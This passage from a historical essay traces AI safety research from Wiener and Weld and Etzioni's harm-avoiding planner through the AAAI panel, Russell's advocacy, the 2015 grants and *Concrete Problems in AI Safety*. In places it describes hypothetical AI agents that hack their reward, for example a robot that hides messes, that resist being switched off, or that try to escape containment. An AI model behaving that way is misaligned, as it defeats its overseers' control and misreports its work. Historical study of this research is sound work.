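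Wiener's warning is early evidence for the older roots, but it is less clear that he belongs with the engineers. He wrote that as machines improved, the takeover Samuel Butler had foreseen was coming "nearer and nearer". In U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interviewer asked whether computers might someday get the upper hand over people, and Wiener answered that there was definitely such a danger unless people took a realistic attitude. That danger is much closer to the one that worries Bostrom than to the hazards covered in an industrial safety manual. Wiener also proposed no research programme in his 1960 paper, which he ended by urging scientists to use their imagination to examine where their new powers might lead.

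### Safety as a property of the whole system

Nancy Leveson published a survey of software safety in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 1986 and later wrote the book *Engineering a Safer World*. She is best known for system safety, an approach that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators and the organisation around them. On this view, a system can be unsafe even when each of its parts works.

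Harding and Kirk-Giannini similarly describe the wider discipline of safety engineering as the study of engineered systems together with the environments in which people build and use them. Its practitioners identify hazards, estimate how likely each one is, and recommend ways to reduce the total risk. The 2018 Uber crash shows why it helps to look beyond the system itself, since a test of the car's vision system alone would have missed the decision to switch off its emergency brake.

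Robotics also has roots in this tradition. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* traces the study of how people interact with robots to engineering psychology, ergonomics and accident analysis. Researchers who work on autonomous systems that operate around people inherited some practices from aerospace, such as mathematical guarantees and physical backups. One of their methods, reachability analysis, uses a model of how nearby people might behave to work out which states a system could get into, and checks that none of them is unsafe.

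The same paper, however, treats this work on autonomy, research on fairness in machine learning, and AI safety as three subfields that "lack a common origin". It traces AI safety to growing fears that AI systems could endanger society, including old worries about a technological singularity. This counts against tracing all of AI safety to engineering, since on this account the engineering tradition leads mostly to a neighbouring field.

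### A planning program that avoids harm

The best evidence for older roots within AI itself is a paper from the 1994 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), fourteen years before that society set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994), subtitled "a call to arms", takes its title from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm. The paper argues that society will reject autonomous agents unless someone finds a credible way of making them safe.

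"The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)", a 1994 paper by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, opens with two hypothetical accidents in which a machine does exactly what it was asked. A construction robot repairs a pothole but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. A software agent, told to free up disk space, deletes irreplaceable files that have no backup.

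Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni worked with planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions leading from the present situation to a goal. They offered two ways to define harm for a planner. The stricter one, a constraint called "dont-disturb", requires a given condition to remain true after every step wherever it was true at the start. For example, if the condition is that a file exists or has a copy on tape, every file that meets it at the start must still meet it after each step.

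Because these constraints are relative to the starting state, an agent does not have to recover a file that was already lost when it began. It only has to avoid adding to the damage. An agent that does nothing therefore satisfies every such constraint, so no set of them can be contradictory. If constraints instead require certain conditions to hold, no general procedure can check whether a set of them is consistent.

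Before adding an action to its plan, the planner checks whether the action could break a constraint. If so, the planner can respond in four ways. Weld and Etzioni illustrate them with an agent about to delete the file paper.tex.

| Response | When it works | The file paper.tex |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The supposed damage was already there at the start | Fails, because the file exists |
| Confront | The action does harm only in some circumstances, and the planner can rule them out | Fails, because deleting always removes the file |
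| Evade | The planner can satisfy the constraint in some other way | Works if the agent first copies the file to tape |
| Refuse | Always available | The agent leaves the file alone and looks for another plan |

The weaker constraint, "restore", has to hold only once the plan is finished. For example, an agent may decompress old mail files to search them, as long as it compresses them again afterwards. An agent must refuse an order that it can carry out only by breaking a "dont-disturb" constraint, but orders take priority over "restore" constraints.

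Weld and Etzioni considered giving the agent a utility function instead, which would score every possible outcome. They decided against it mainly because the agent might have to examine every plan to find the best one, which would take too much computation. Their agent accepts any plan that reaches the goal within its constraints. This also happens to avoid the problem illustrated by Bostrom's paperclip maximiser.

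They acknowledged that some problems remained unsolved. Some harm is acceptable when a goal requires it, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette, but they had no efficient way to make an agent keep that harm to a minimum. They also discussed an agent that would stop people from harming themselves, as the second half of Asimov's law requires. Users would probably find it extremely annoying, and it might spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent instead of doing useful work.

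The bigger limitation is that they assumed a world where the agent knows everything relevant, nothing changes unless the agent changes it, and every action has a predictable result. Someone also has to write down each condition that matters. None of this would hold for an advanced AI system, and their agent has no reason to resist or mislead its operators. Still, they precisely defined unintended damage and gave an algorithm that avoided it, neither of which appeared in Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* seven years later.

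Etzioni later said that the people worried about superintelligence were not the ones working on AI. That view is consistent with the 1994 paper, which is about road repairs and disk space. His example shows that someone could reject the fear of superintelligence and still regard accidents from AI agents as a serious research problem.

Others in computing wrote on the subject in those years. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) discussed what the laws implied for information technology and ran in two parts in *IEEE Computer*, a magazine for the whole profession. *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2001) responded to Weld and Etzioni's call to arms seven years later, at a workshop on intelligent agents in Seattle. These papers show that mainstream researchers could publish on the safety of AI agents as early as the 1990s, but they aren't evidence that many did.

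### What a review of 383 papers found

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh make the case for engineering roots with numbers. They searched the databases Web of Science and Scopus on 1 November 2023. To count, a paper needed each of the following in its title, abstract or keywords:

- a term for AI or machine learning
- a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align"
- a term connected with a stage in a system's life, such as "design", "data", "train", "operate" or "remove"

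The search produced 2,666 papers. Tracing citations from 11 influential papers added another 117, including some important work from outside the journals. The 11 included *Concrete Problems* and a 2015 paper on research priorities by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, so the existential risk researchers and their allies had some representation from the start.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh then read titles and abstracts, and afterwards full texts. They removed papers that were not mainly about AI, papers that stated no clear need for safe AI algorithms, and papers too specific to one application. That left 383, about one in seven, which they sorted by the risk each addressed. From the largest group to the smallest, the eight types are:

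| Risk type | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Errors caused by corrupted, mislabelled or unusual data |
| Lack of monitoring | Systems whose workings nobody can inspect; breaches of privacy |
| System misspecification | Wrong requirements, poor modelling choices, slow retraining |
| Lack of control enforcement | Agents whose goals don't match human preferences |
| Unsafe exploration | Agents that do damage while learning by trial and error |
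| Adversarial attacks | Inputs or training data that someone has altered to fool the system |
| Non-stationary distributions | Conditions that change after training |
| Undesirable behaviour | Agents that rewrite themselves, seize their reward signal or resist correction; superintelligence |

The papers that directly discuss existential risk belong to the last and smallest group. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mapped which terms appear together in titles and abstracts, found four clusters, and matched each to an older discipline. Work on trust and human welfare resembles safety practice in aviation and medicine, the safe control of learning agents resembles control theory, accurate classification resembles reliability engineering, and defence against attacks resembles cybersecurity. They conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of ordinary technological safety and should not be viewed mainly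 in terms of existential risk, though they say they don't want to diminish existential risk as a subject.

The review is good evidence against the idea that everyone who works on AI safety worries about extinction, but it is much weaker evidence about accidents from advanced AI, partly because of its search terms. In statistics, a "robust" method is one that a few bad data points can't spoil, and people were developing such methods for reasons that had nothing to do with powerful AI. A paper on sorting noisy images could pass the search with the words "machine learning", "robust" and "model" in its abstract. The later screening must have removed many such papers, but evidently not all of them. One of the four clusters is about the accuracy of methods such as random forests, which classify data by combining the votes of many simple decision trees and don't raise the concern that an AI might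 disable its off-switch.

The choice of databases biases the result in the same direction. Preprints were included mainly through citation tracing, and forum posts not at all. Yudkowsky published his early writing on safety as reports from his own institute. A search of journals and conference proceedings was bound to find few such works, however influential they were.

The eight categories may also make the existential risk researchers' share look smaller than it is, because readers could count only "undesirable behaviour" as their contribution. "Lack of control enforcement", the fourth-largest category, also includes the alignment problem, which is the mismatch between an agent's goals and human preferences, and the worry that a trained system might itself turn out to be an optimiser with its own goal.

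A more basic problem with using the review as history is that its yearly counts start in 2015 and climb from 2016, after the publication of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and most of the events in the previous history. The review shows what researchers were publishing by 2023, but very little about who began the work or why. The parallels with older disciplines don't establish that the work grew out of them. Research on safe learning agents might look like control theory because the researchers had trained as control engineers, or because anyone who wants to keep a machine within limits ends up with similar mathematics. Deciding between these explanations would take evidence about what the researchers had read and where they had trained.

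### How much of the dispute is about a definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini discuss an engineering definition of AI safety, alongside a broad one that covers any harm from AI and a catastrophic one. Under the engineering definition, AI safety is a branch of safety engineering and includes only work that uses that discipline's methods.

Who founded the field depends largely on which definition is used. Under the broad definition, existential risk researchers can't have founded it, because Weld and Etzioni were already working in it in 1994. Under the catastrophic definition, existential risk researchers almost necessarily founded it. Under the engineering definition, the field began with engineers, but it excludes the arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom.

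Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour the broad definition, but their arguments are about how to organise research now, so they give little help to anyone who wants to use that definition as history. They ask which concept of AI safety it would be best to have, and judge each candidate by how well it unifies the research and how much harm it would help to prevent. One reason they give is that the same flaw can cause small harms and large ones. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because of what was in its training text. Another is that the catastrophic definition admits work on present systems only if someone can show that the work will carry over to future ones, which favours researchers who already accept that definition. On the past, they say that the catastrophic understanding "has been around as long as the phrase" AI safety, and cite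 MIRI's explanation of its own work as evidence.

The subject of accidents from advanced AI is narrower than harm in general but broader than catastrophe. Defining it this way leaves some historical questions that no definition can answer.

Who first described a failure depends on the kind of failure. Wiener has a strong claim to have first described the machine with the wrong purpose, although I. J. Good had written a year earlier about giving machines the aim of serving people. Weld and Etzioni have a strong claim to have first described the agent that does damage on the way to its goal. For the agent with a reason to prevent its own shutdown, existential risk researchers have the better claim, since Omohundro gave the general argument. A reactor can fail in many ways, but it doesn't plan around its safety systems, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini write that traditional safety engineering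 has no analogue for harms from autonomous AI agents.

Safety engineers kept working on accidents, but in aircraft, power stations and conventional software, while most of the early writers on intelligent machines soon turned to other subjects. Weld and Etzioni linked the two literatures by citing Leveson's survey, but only to ask how the safety of agents relates to the safety of software in general, a question they left open.

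The hardest question is whether later researchers learned from earlier ones or arrived at the same ideas independently. The LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* quotes the passages about the war game and the sorcerer's apprentice and describes being "struck by the strong overlap" with what the forum had been discussing. This is only a small clue, but the poster seems to have met the ideas on the forum before finding them in Wiener.

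## How mainstream AI researchers first responded, 2008 to 2017

AI researchers began to examine these fears as a profession in 2008, and most of those involved thought the danger was remote. By 2016, thousands of people had signed an open letter calling for research on safe AI, and leading companies were hiring people to do it. Many supporters of the research still thought the fear of extinction was misplaced.

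### The AAAI panel

While president of AAAI, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft set up the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI lists 25 members, all established researchers, including Andrew Ng, Tom Dietterich and Oren Etzioni. Etzioni had co-written the 1994 paper on planning programs that avoid harm. Nobody on the panel came from an institute that studied existential risk.

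AAAI asked the panel to consider when AI might match or surpass human abilities and what that would do to society. It also wanted a response to worries about losing control of intelligent machines. AAAI traced these worries to Good, Vinge, science fiction and popular films. After several months of email and phone calls, 19 members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the dangers of recombinant DNA in 1975.

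*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup that studied these ideas suggested telling the public how unlikely such radical outcomes were. But its members agreed that more research into understanding and verifying how complex systems behave would be valuable "to minimize unexpected outcomes". Some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion and technical work on how likely one was.

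The panel therefore supported research on accidents but rejected the main reason existential risk researchers gave for it. Its scepticism is hard to assess, because Horvitz and Selman recommended sharing the reasons for scientists' "overall comfort" but didn't give them. They attributed the fears to laypeople, futurists and novelists, and did not discuss Omohundro's paper on AI drives, published the year before.

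The panel felt no urgency because its situation differed from that of the biologists in 1975. The biologists had faced rapid advances and had recently paused some of their own experiments, whereas AI scientists openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing. They had watched AI fall short of its promises for decades, so they had some reason to doubt that it would suddenly advance beyond their control.

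### Stuart Russell speaks out

Stuart Russell of Berkeley was the first prominent AI scientist to argue publicly that the danger was real. He and Peter Norvig of Google wrote the standard textbook on AI, and its 2010 edition already cited Yudkowsky and Omohundro. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who has written a memoir of these years, dates Russell's advocacy to a 2013 panel at IJCAI, a major AI conference, a year before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was published.

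In April 2014 Russell published an article in the Huffington Post with three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They argued that the short-term effects of AI depend on who controls it, and the long-term effects on "whether it can be controlled at all". They complained that hardly anyone was doing serious research on the question outside four small institutes: one each in Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley, and Tegmark's own Future of Life Institute.

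Russell gave a more technical version on the website Edge that November. If the state of the world depends on *n* variables and a system's objective includes only *k* of them, a system that optimises the objective will often push the other variables to extreme values, because the objective doesn't penalise this. For example, a system told to minimise delivery times, with no mention of road safety, would choose a plan that saved a minute however many crashes it caused, as long as the crashes didn't delay deliveries.

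This happens only when changing a neglected variable helps with the objective. A delivery system, for example, would gain nothing by changing the colour of its vans. But the more ways a system can affect the world, the more neglected variables it is likely to benefit from changing. Russell's version doesn't require an intelligence explosion or an assumption about which goals are most common, so several objections to Bostrom's argument don't apply to it.

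He also thought that his colleagues defined their field too narrowly. Nuclear fusion researchers treat containing the reaction as a central part of their work, and he wanted AI researchers to treat control the same way.

### Puerto Rico and the open letter

The two communities met in San Juan on the first weekend of January 2015. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), Jaan Tallinn, the institute and the Cambridge centre on existential risk provided the money and organisational support. The scientific committee was much more mainstream. Its 11 members included the textbook's two authors, both chairs of the AAAI panel and the three founders of DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought the year before. Tegmark was the only member who ran an institute concerned with existential risk.

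The organisers admitted no journalists and let nobody share a talk without the speaker's permission. The first sessions covered jobs and when human-level AI might arrive. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk then spoke on whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction, and Yudkowsky and Vinge joined the panel with Shane Legg of DeepMind.

In his talk in *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman explained how opinion had changed since the AAAI panel. At the time of the panel, AI researchers had found the warnings from outside their field too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Five years later a good fraction of them had changed their minds, mainly because machines were starting to see and hear. Researchers had long had methods for planning and reasoning, but these relied on something else to supply perception, so they all became more useful once machines could perceive. Selman added that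 hardly anyone had foreseen the success of deep learning, which trains large neural networks on a great deal of data.

In Selman's account, technical progress changed researchers' minds, and philosophical argument had little effect. He was describing his colleagues from memory, but he was well placed to do so because he had chaired the panel whose view he was revising. The existential risk researchers had still developed ideas that mainstream researchers could use once they changed their minds. Selman called one promising approach "Friendly AI by design" and credited it to Russell, although Yudkowsky had been writing about Friendly AI since 2001.

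Selman saw no agreement on what to do. The biologists of 1975 could ban certain experiments, but a ban on the technology behind a dangerous AI system would also affect self-driving cars. He preferred to build safeguards into the systems, either by proving limits on their behaviour or by having separate AI modules monitor them.

The open letter that followed asked for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and its organisers published a list of suitable research with it. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) divided the technical part into four areas, each with a short-term and a long-term version. Daniel Dewey, who co-wrote the paper, worked at Bostrom's institute.

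| Area | Question | Short-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does the system meet its specification? | Proving that a self-driving car's software does what its designers specified | Proving that a system stays safe while it rewrites itself |
| Validity | Is the specification what people want? | A robot vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt so that it can collect it again | Teaching a system human values that nobody can write down |
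| Security | Can outsiders manipulate it? | Protecting AI systems from hackers | Containing a system that might itself try to get out |
| Control | Can people fix it if they built it wrong? | Handing control of a car back to its driver | Designing a system that doesn't resist being switched off |

Success at verification doesn't guarantee success at validity, or vice versa. A proof about a system shows that if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, the system's behaviour meets certain requirements. The assumptions might be false, or the requirements might be wrong. The vacuum cleaner had the wrong requirements because its designers rewarded it for collecting dirt when they wanted a clean floor. Russell and colleagues pointed out that nobody can prove that a requirement is the right one, because what people want has no formal definition to check it against.

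The table's long-term examples came largely from the existential risk researchers' literature, including *Corrigibility* and *Superintelligence*, while its short-term examples belonged to established research. Presenting the ideas this way let computer scientists work on all four areas even if they thought superintelligence was nonsense.

Russell and colleagues compared the long-term work to insurance. Homeowners insure against fire even though they think a fire is unlikely, and Russell and colleagues argued that a modest investment in safety is likewise justified if the chance of very capable AI isn't negligible. They thought few people could confidently call that chance negligible, and cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. The argument justifies a small programme only if work done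 so far in advance is useful, which one expert's mistake can't show.

They quoted the AAAI panel selectively in support. They kept the panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion and its call for more research, but replaced its scepticism about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems" with an ellipsis. The omitted part conflicted most directly with their long-term agenda, so a reader would have thought the panel closer to their view than it was.

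More than 8,000 people eventually signed the letter. They included DeepMind's founders and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook and did not believe that machines would try to take over. Signing the letter therefore showed that someone supported research on robust AI, but revealed little about their views on existential risk.

### Musk's gift and the 2015 grants

According to Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, wide agreement with the letter led Musk to give $10 million for research. The Future of Life Institute asked for proposals and reported about 300 applications, which requested about $100 million in total (Future of Life Institute, 2015). It invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals. On 1 July it announced 37 winners, who were to share about $7 million, although its *2015 AI Safety Grant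 Program* later put the total at $6.5 million.

Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 to this round of grants. It described the round as the first explicitly meant to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety, and hoped it would help the field grow. A few months earlier, it had named AI a priority among global catastrophic risks. Donors who were worried about catastrophe therefore funded the first organised mainstream research on the subject.

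Dietterich, by then president of AAAI, received a grant to study how a learning system can recognise a situation its designers did not anticipate and ask a human for help. Manuela Veloso, a former AAAI president, received one to work on robots that explain their decisions. Another grant funded a project to enable planning programs to recognise harmful side effects, the problem Weld and Etzioni had studied in 1994.

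Existential risk researchers also received a good share of the funding. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists $1.5 million for a research centre under Bostrom, more than a fifth of the money. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes this as a joint grant to the Oxford and Cambridge institutes. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI received money to improve the small mathematical models in *Corrigibility*, and Paul Christiano and AI Impacts also received grants. Other projects dealt with jobs, liability and autonomous weapons, which are not necessarily connected with extinction.

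Eighteen months later, Open Philanthropy reviewed the results. By the institute's count, its grant holders had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or attended 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy's staff thought four of the projects especially likely to help the field grow, and nine others good enough that they might have funded them directly. But eight grants had gone to people or organisations in effective altruism who would probably have done something similar anyway.

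The reviewers had also become more worried that some academics were describing research they would have done anyway as AI safety. The 37 grants are therefore not evidence that 37 researchers had changed their minds about safety. Many projects received about $60,000 a year, less than the reviewers expected a single graduate student to cost, so the grants could not pay for much new work. Deep learning, which would soon dominate AI, was also somewhat under-represented. Open Philanthropy suspected that small budgets had led some strong applicants from leading institutions to withdraw.

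Dario Amodei, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, sat on the review panel. He argued for 11 proposals to advance to the second round. Ten did, and four of those received funding. The following year he was lead author on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

### A Berkeley centre, two companies and a workshop

Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI in August 2016 to study how machines could learn what people want and act on it. He already had grants from DARPA, a research agency of the American military, and the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce the centre without substantial further funding, and recommended about $5.6 million over five years. The centre established the subject in one of the world's leading computer science departments, and Open Philanthropy, its largest funder, supported it mainly because of existential risk.

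The companies' links with the older community were personal as well as financial. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, with Musk and the deep learning researcher Ilya Sutskever among its founders. Both had attended the Puerto Rico conference, as had Christiano, who joined OpenAI's safety team in 2017, after Amodei had arrived to lead safety research. DeepMind was building its own safety team at about the same time, and its members included Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute who had helped organise the conference.

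OpenAI's founders talked a good deal about safety, and Krueger remembers it as a non-profit "focused on AI safety", but most of its staff were trying to build more capable AI. That was also DeepMind's main purpose. The safety teams at both were small groups in organisations working hard to build the systems that existential risk researchers feared.

Krueger recalls that the first workshop on AI safety at a top machine learning conference took place in 2016. He seems to mean Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, which was held at ICML in New York that June and supported by one of the 2015 grants. In *CfP*, the workshop's call for papers, Steinhardt (2016) asked how people can be confident that a system that worked well in the past will continue to do so. The call invited work on withstanding unfamiliar or hostile inputs, adapting to large changes in the environment, and letting humans monitor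 large systems and intervene. Its practical examples were self-driving cars and surgical assistants.

Superintelligence didn't appear in the call, but two of the six organisers, Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor, worked at MIRI. Dietterich was also an organiser. A second workshop followed at NIPS (now NeurIPS) that December. Its aim, according to NeurIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, was to strengthen "reliability engineering" for machine learning. CSER, the Cambridge centre on existential risk, co-sponsored the workshop, counted 29 papers and said such workshops "embed safety in the wider field".

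These descriptions are compatible, since the same paper could interest both an engineer who wanted a reliable car and a philosopher who worried about extinction. They also make it hard to say which tradition the work belonged to. A reader could not have told from most of the topics in the call why MIRI cared about them.

### The sceptics' reasons

Andrew Ng, who had attended the AAAI panel's meeting and by 2015 was chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, gave the best-known objection. He said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He was claiming that the problem was too far away for anyone to do useful work on it, not that it could never arise.

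The insurance argument is only a partial answer to this, because even someone who thinks advanced AI is possible might doubt that research done decades early will apply to whatever people eventually build. Existential risk researchers studied this problem themselves. One of the 2015 grants went to Owen Cotton-Barratt, at Oxford, to compare the value of safety work aimed at different dates. He wrote in his summary that superintelligent systems would probably arrive many years later and have different architectures from those of the day. This uncertainty could be a reason to work on general questions, such as how to specify a goal, rather than on the details of any one design, but it could also be a reason to wait.

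In a question-and-answer session on Quora in 2016, LeCun argued that people become violent, feel jealous and compete for resources because evolution gave them those tendencies. He thought machines would have them only if somebody built them in, and he saw no reason why anyone would. This is a good answer to Vinge's house analogy, but a poor one to Omohundro and Russell, whose arguments depend on a machine pursuing a goal, whatever it feels. To answer them, LeCun would have needed to show that useful machines won't pursue goals in that way, or that their designers will easily prevent the side effects.

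Other critics thought the subject took attention away from harms already happening. Ng said that talk of killer robots distracted people from the effect of automation on jobs. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, made this criticism in "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem", a New York Times article published in June 2016. She described software that rated black defendants as more likely to reoffend than they were, and suggested that affluent white men worried about superintelligence partly because present systems seldom harmed them.

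This is an argument about priorities, since present harms don't make future ones less likely. It depends on whether attention to one kind of harm comes at the expense of the other. The 2015 grants are weak evidence of such a trade-off in funding, since they also paid for research on jobs and weapons, and Musk might not have given the money to AI research otherwise. Public attention is scarcer than money, and the critics had more reason to complain about how it was divided, since newspapers printed many more pictures of the Terminator than of courtroom software.

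Finally, some researchers questioned whether the people worried about superintelligence were qualified to have an opinion. Etzioni said they were not the ones doing AI research, and Krueger recalls colleagues dismissing Bostrom's book as "philosophy". This objection never fully answered the arguments, though it is reasonable to want technical knowledge from people who predict what a technology will do. It also became harder to make once Russell and Legg shared the concern. According to Krueger, machine learning researchers then wrote Russell off as a specialist in "good old-fashioned AI", the approaches that came before machine learning.

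### Etzioni's poll

In September 2016 Etzioni tried to settle what experts thought by reporting in MIT Technology Review on a poll of AAAI fellows, senior researchers whom the society honours for their contributions. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought people would achieve it. Of 193 fellows, 80 (41 per cent) replied.

| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
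|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni combined the last two groups and concluded that 92.5 per cent of respondents thought superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Some fellows had added comments, and one called Bostrom a professional scaremonger. Etzioni also criticised the surveys Bostrom used in his book, which drew partly on people at conferences about advanced AI, who were likely to take the idea seriously. He worried that gloomy predictions ignored AI's potential to prevent medical errors and car accidents.

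Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell replied in the same magazine that November. They pointed out that Bostrom's argument didn't depend on superintelligence arriving soon, so a poll about dates couldn't refute it. Russell, an AAAI fellow, had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, so Etzioni had counted one of the most prominent advocates of research on the danger as evidence that experts weren't worried. Bostrom had also written that the surveys in his book gave too little weight to late dates.

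They also noted that Etzioni hadn't asked about risk. In Bostrom's surveys, which did cover risk, more than half of the respondents gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity. But Etzioni's criticism of how respondents to Bostrom's surveys were chosen applies to that result too.

The reply is right that the poll couldn't show how seriously the fellows took the problem. Someone who chose "more than 25 years" could have had 2045 or the year 3000 in mind, and might have thought the problem urgent or absurd. The poll is still useful evidence of when the fellows expected superintelligence. Only six of those who responded expected it by 2041, and a quarter thought it would never come, so the view that it might be near was unusual among senior AI researchers in 2016.

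### How colleagues reacted

Krueger's memoir gives some idea of what these disagreements were like in person. He is not neutral, since he was working on AI safety because he feared extinction, and he considers none of the criticisms of *Superintelligence* very good. He also wrote in 2026, long after the conversations he describes. As one participant's recollection, the memoir should carry less weight than what researchers wrote at the time.

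He remembers open mockery early on, and says that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun, the three best-known pioneers of deep learning, played down the risk. Their field was finally succeeding after years of neglect, and he thinks they didn't want to hear that the success might be dangerous. Bengio soon came to think that a few people should probably work on the problem, though he considered other problems more pressing. Both he and Hinton later took the risk much more seriously.

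By about 2016, Krueger's colleagues had become polite. When he told people at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone, they said it sounded cool and described their own work on computer vision or another subject. If he asked whether they were worried, most said not really. He felt they were treating him like a cult member and changing the subject to avoid hearing more about his beliefs.

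He found this strange, but it fits what mainstream researchers had been saying publicly since 2009. Most of them accepted unexpected behaviour as a respectable research subject but didn't believe that AI was likely to kill them, so they would have had little to say to Krueger beyond wishing him luck.

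## Where the problems on the machine learning agenda came from

David Krueger's colleagues could dismiss the risk of extinction and still find some of his problems interesting. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June 2016, described five such problems in machine learning terms. These should trace back to Yudkowsky, Bostrom and their circle if existential risk researchers founded the field, or to older work in AI and engineering if the engineering account is right. The references in this paper and others from around the same time make it possible to check each problem separately.

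A paper's references are imperfect evidence of where its ideas came from. Researchers sometimes reinvent an idea and find the earlier version later, and sometimes they don't cite things they have read. But a citation at the point where a paper introduces a problem is stronger evidence than similarity between two texts.

### Five problems and a cleaning robot

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had six authors, all machine learning researchers. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford, Paul Christiano at Berkeley and John Schulman at OpenAI. Some had close ties to the older community of existential risk researchers. Christiano had one of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants, and Amodei had helped to review the applications. The paper's acknowledgements include Toby Ord and Daniel Dewey, who had both worked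 at Bostrom's institute, and Jessica Taylor of MIRI, alongside Google's Peter Norvig and Jeff Dean.

Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where the design went wrong, and used the robot that cleans an office to illustrate each kind.

| Problem | What goes wrong | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective covers the task but leaves out everything else | Knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way |
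| Reward hacking | The objective has a loophole | Covers a mess with something it can't see through |
| Scalable oversight | People can judge the system's behaviour properly, but not often enough | Has to tell stray sweet wrappers from lost phones without asking about each one |
| Safe exploration | Learning by trial and error includes harmful trials | Tries putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
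| Distributional shift | Conditions differ from those in training | Uses harsh factory cleaning materials in an office |

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" acknowledged that most public discussion of accidents was about superintelligence, but argued that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents". It said that discussions of such scenarios tended to become speculative and imprecise, as the computer scientists Ernest Davis and Neil Lawrence had complained in response to Bostrom's book. It instead proposed experiments that anyone with a computer could run. In one, an agent has to move a block through a room full of vases, and the layout changes every time so that the agent can't memorise a safe route.

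"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described a large literature on safe exploration and distributional shift but much less on side effects and reward hacking, with scalable oversight somewhere in between. It suggested that the simple systems of the past gave researchers little reason to study side effects or reward hacking, because side effects are much more likely in complicated environments and an agent may have to be quite sophisticated to exploit its reward in a dangerous way. If this is right, people who had been imagining very capable agents had a head start on these two problems.

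In its section on related efforts, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" praised engineers who had mathematically verified the American government's aircraft collision avoidance system, but noted that such proofs are often impossible for machine learning. It also acknowledged that MIRI had already studied some of the same issues, though more philosophically.

### Side effects

If an agent's only reward is for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase in its way. Its designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but would then need one for damaging walls, another for shorting out sockets, and so on.

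Amodei and colleagues likened the problem of avoiding side effects to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A program that reasons in logic can't infer that moving a box leaves the walls the same colour unless someone states that rule, and nobody can list every fact that an action leaves unchanged. The frame problem is about working out what stays the same, while the problem of side effects is about making sure that it does. The similarity doesn't show that work on the frame problem led to work on side effects.

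Weld and Etzioni's 1994 planner is a much closer match, because it was built to avoid this kind of damage. Amodei and colleagues cited it only in their section on related efforts, as a call to formalise Asimov's law. When they introduced side effects, they credited an informal 2012 piece on agents that have a low impact on the world, by Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute.

Armstrong developed the idea with the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, a paper they had written two years earlier, start from superintelligence. An AI with the goal of filtering spam could achieve it by shutting down the internet. They proposed giving it the score

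*U* = *u* − *μR*

where *u* measures success at the task, *R* measures the AI's impact, and *μ* sets how much impact matters. The task score has an upper limit, but the penalty has none, so the AI can't justify an enormous impact by doing the task enormously well.

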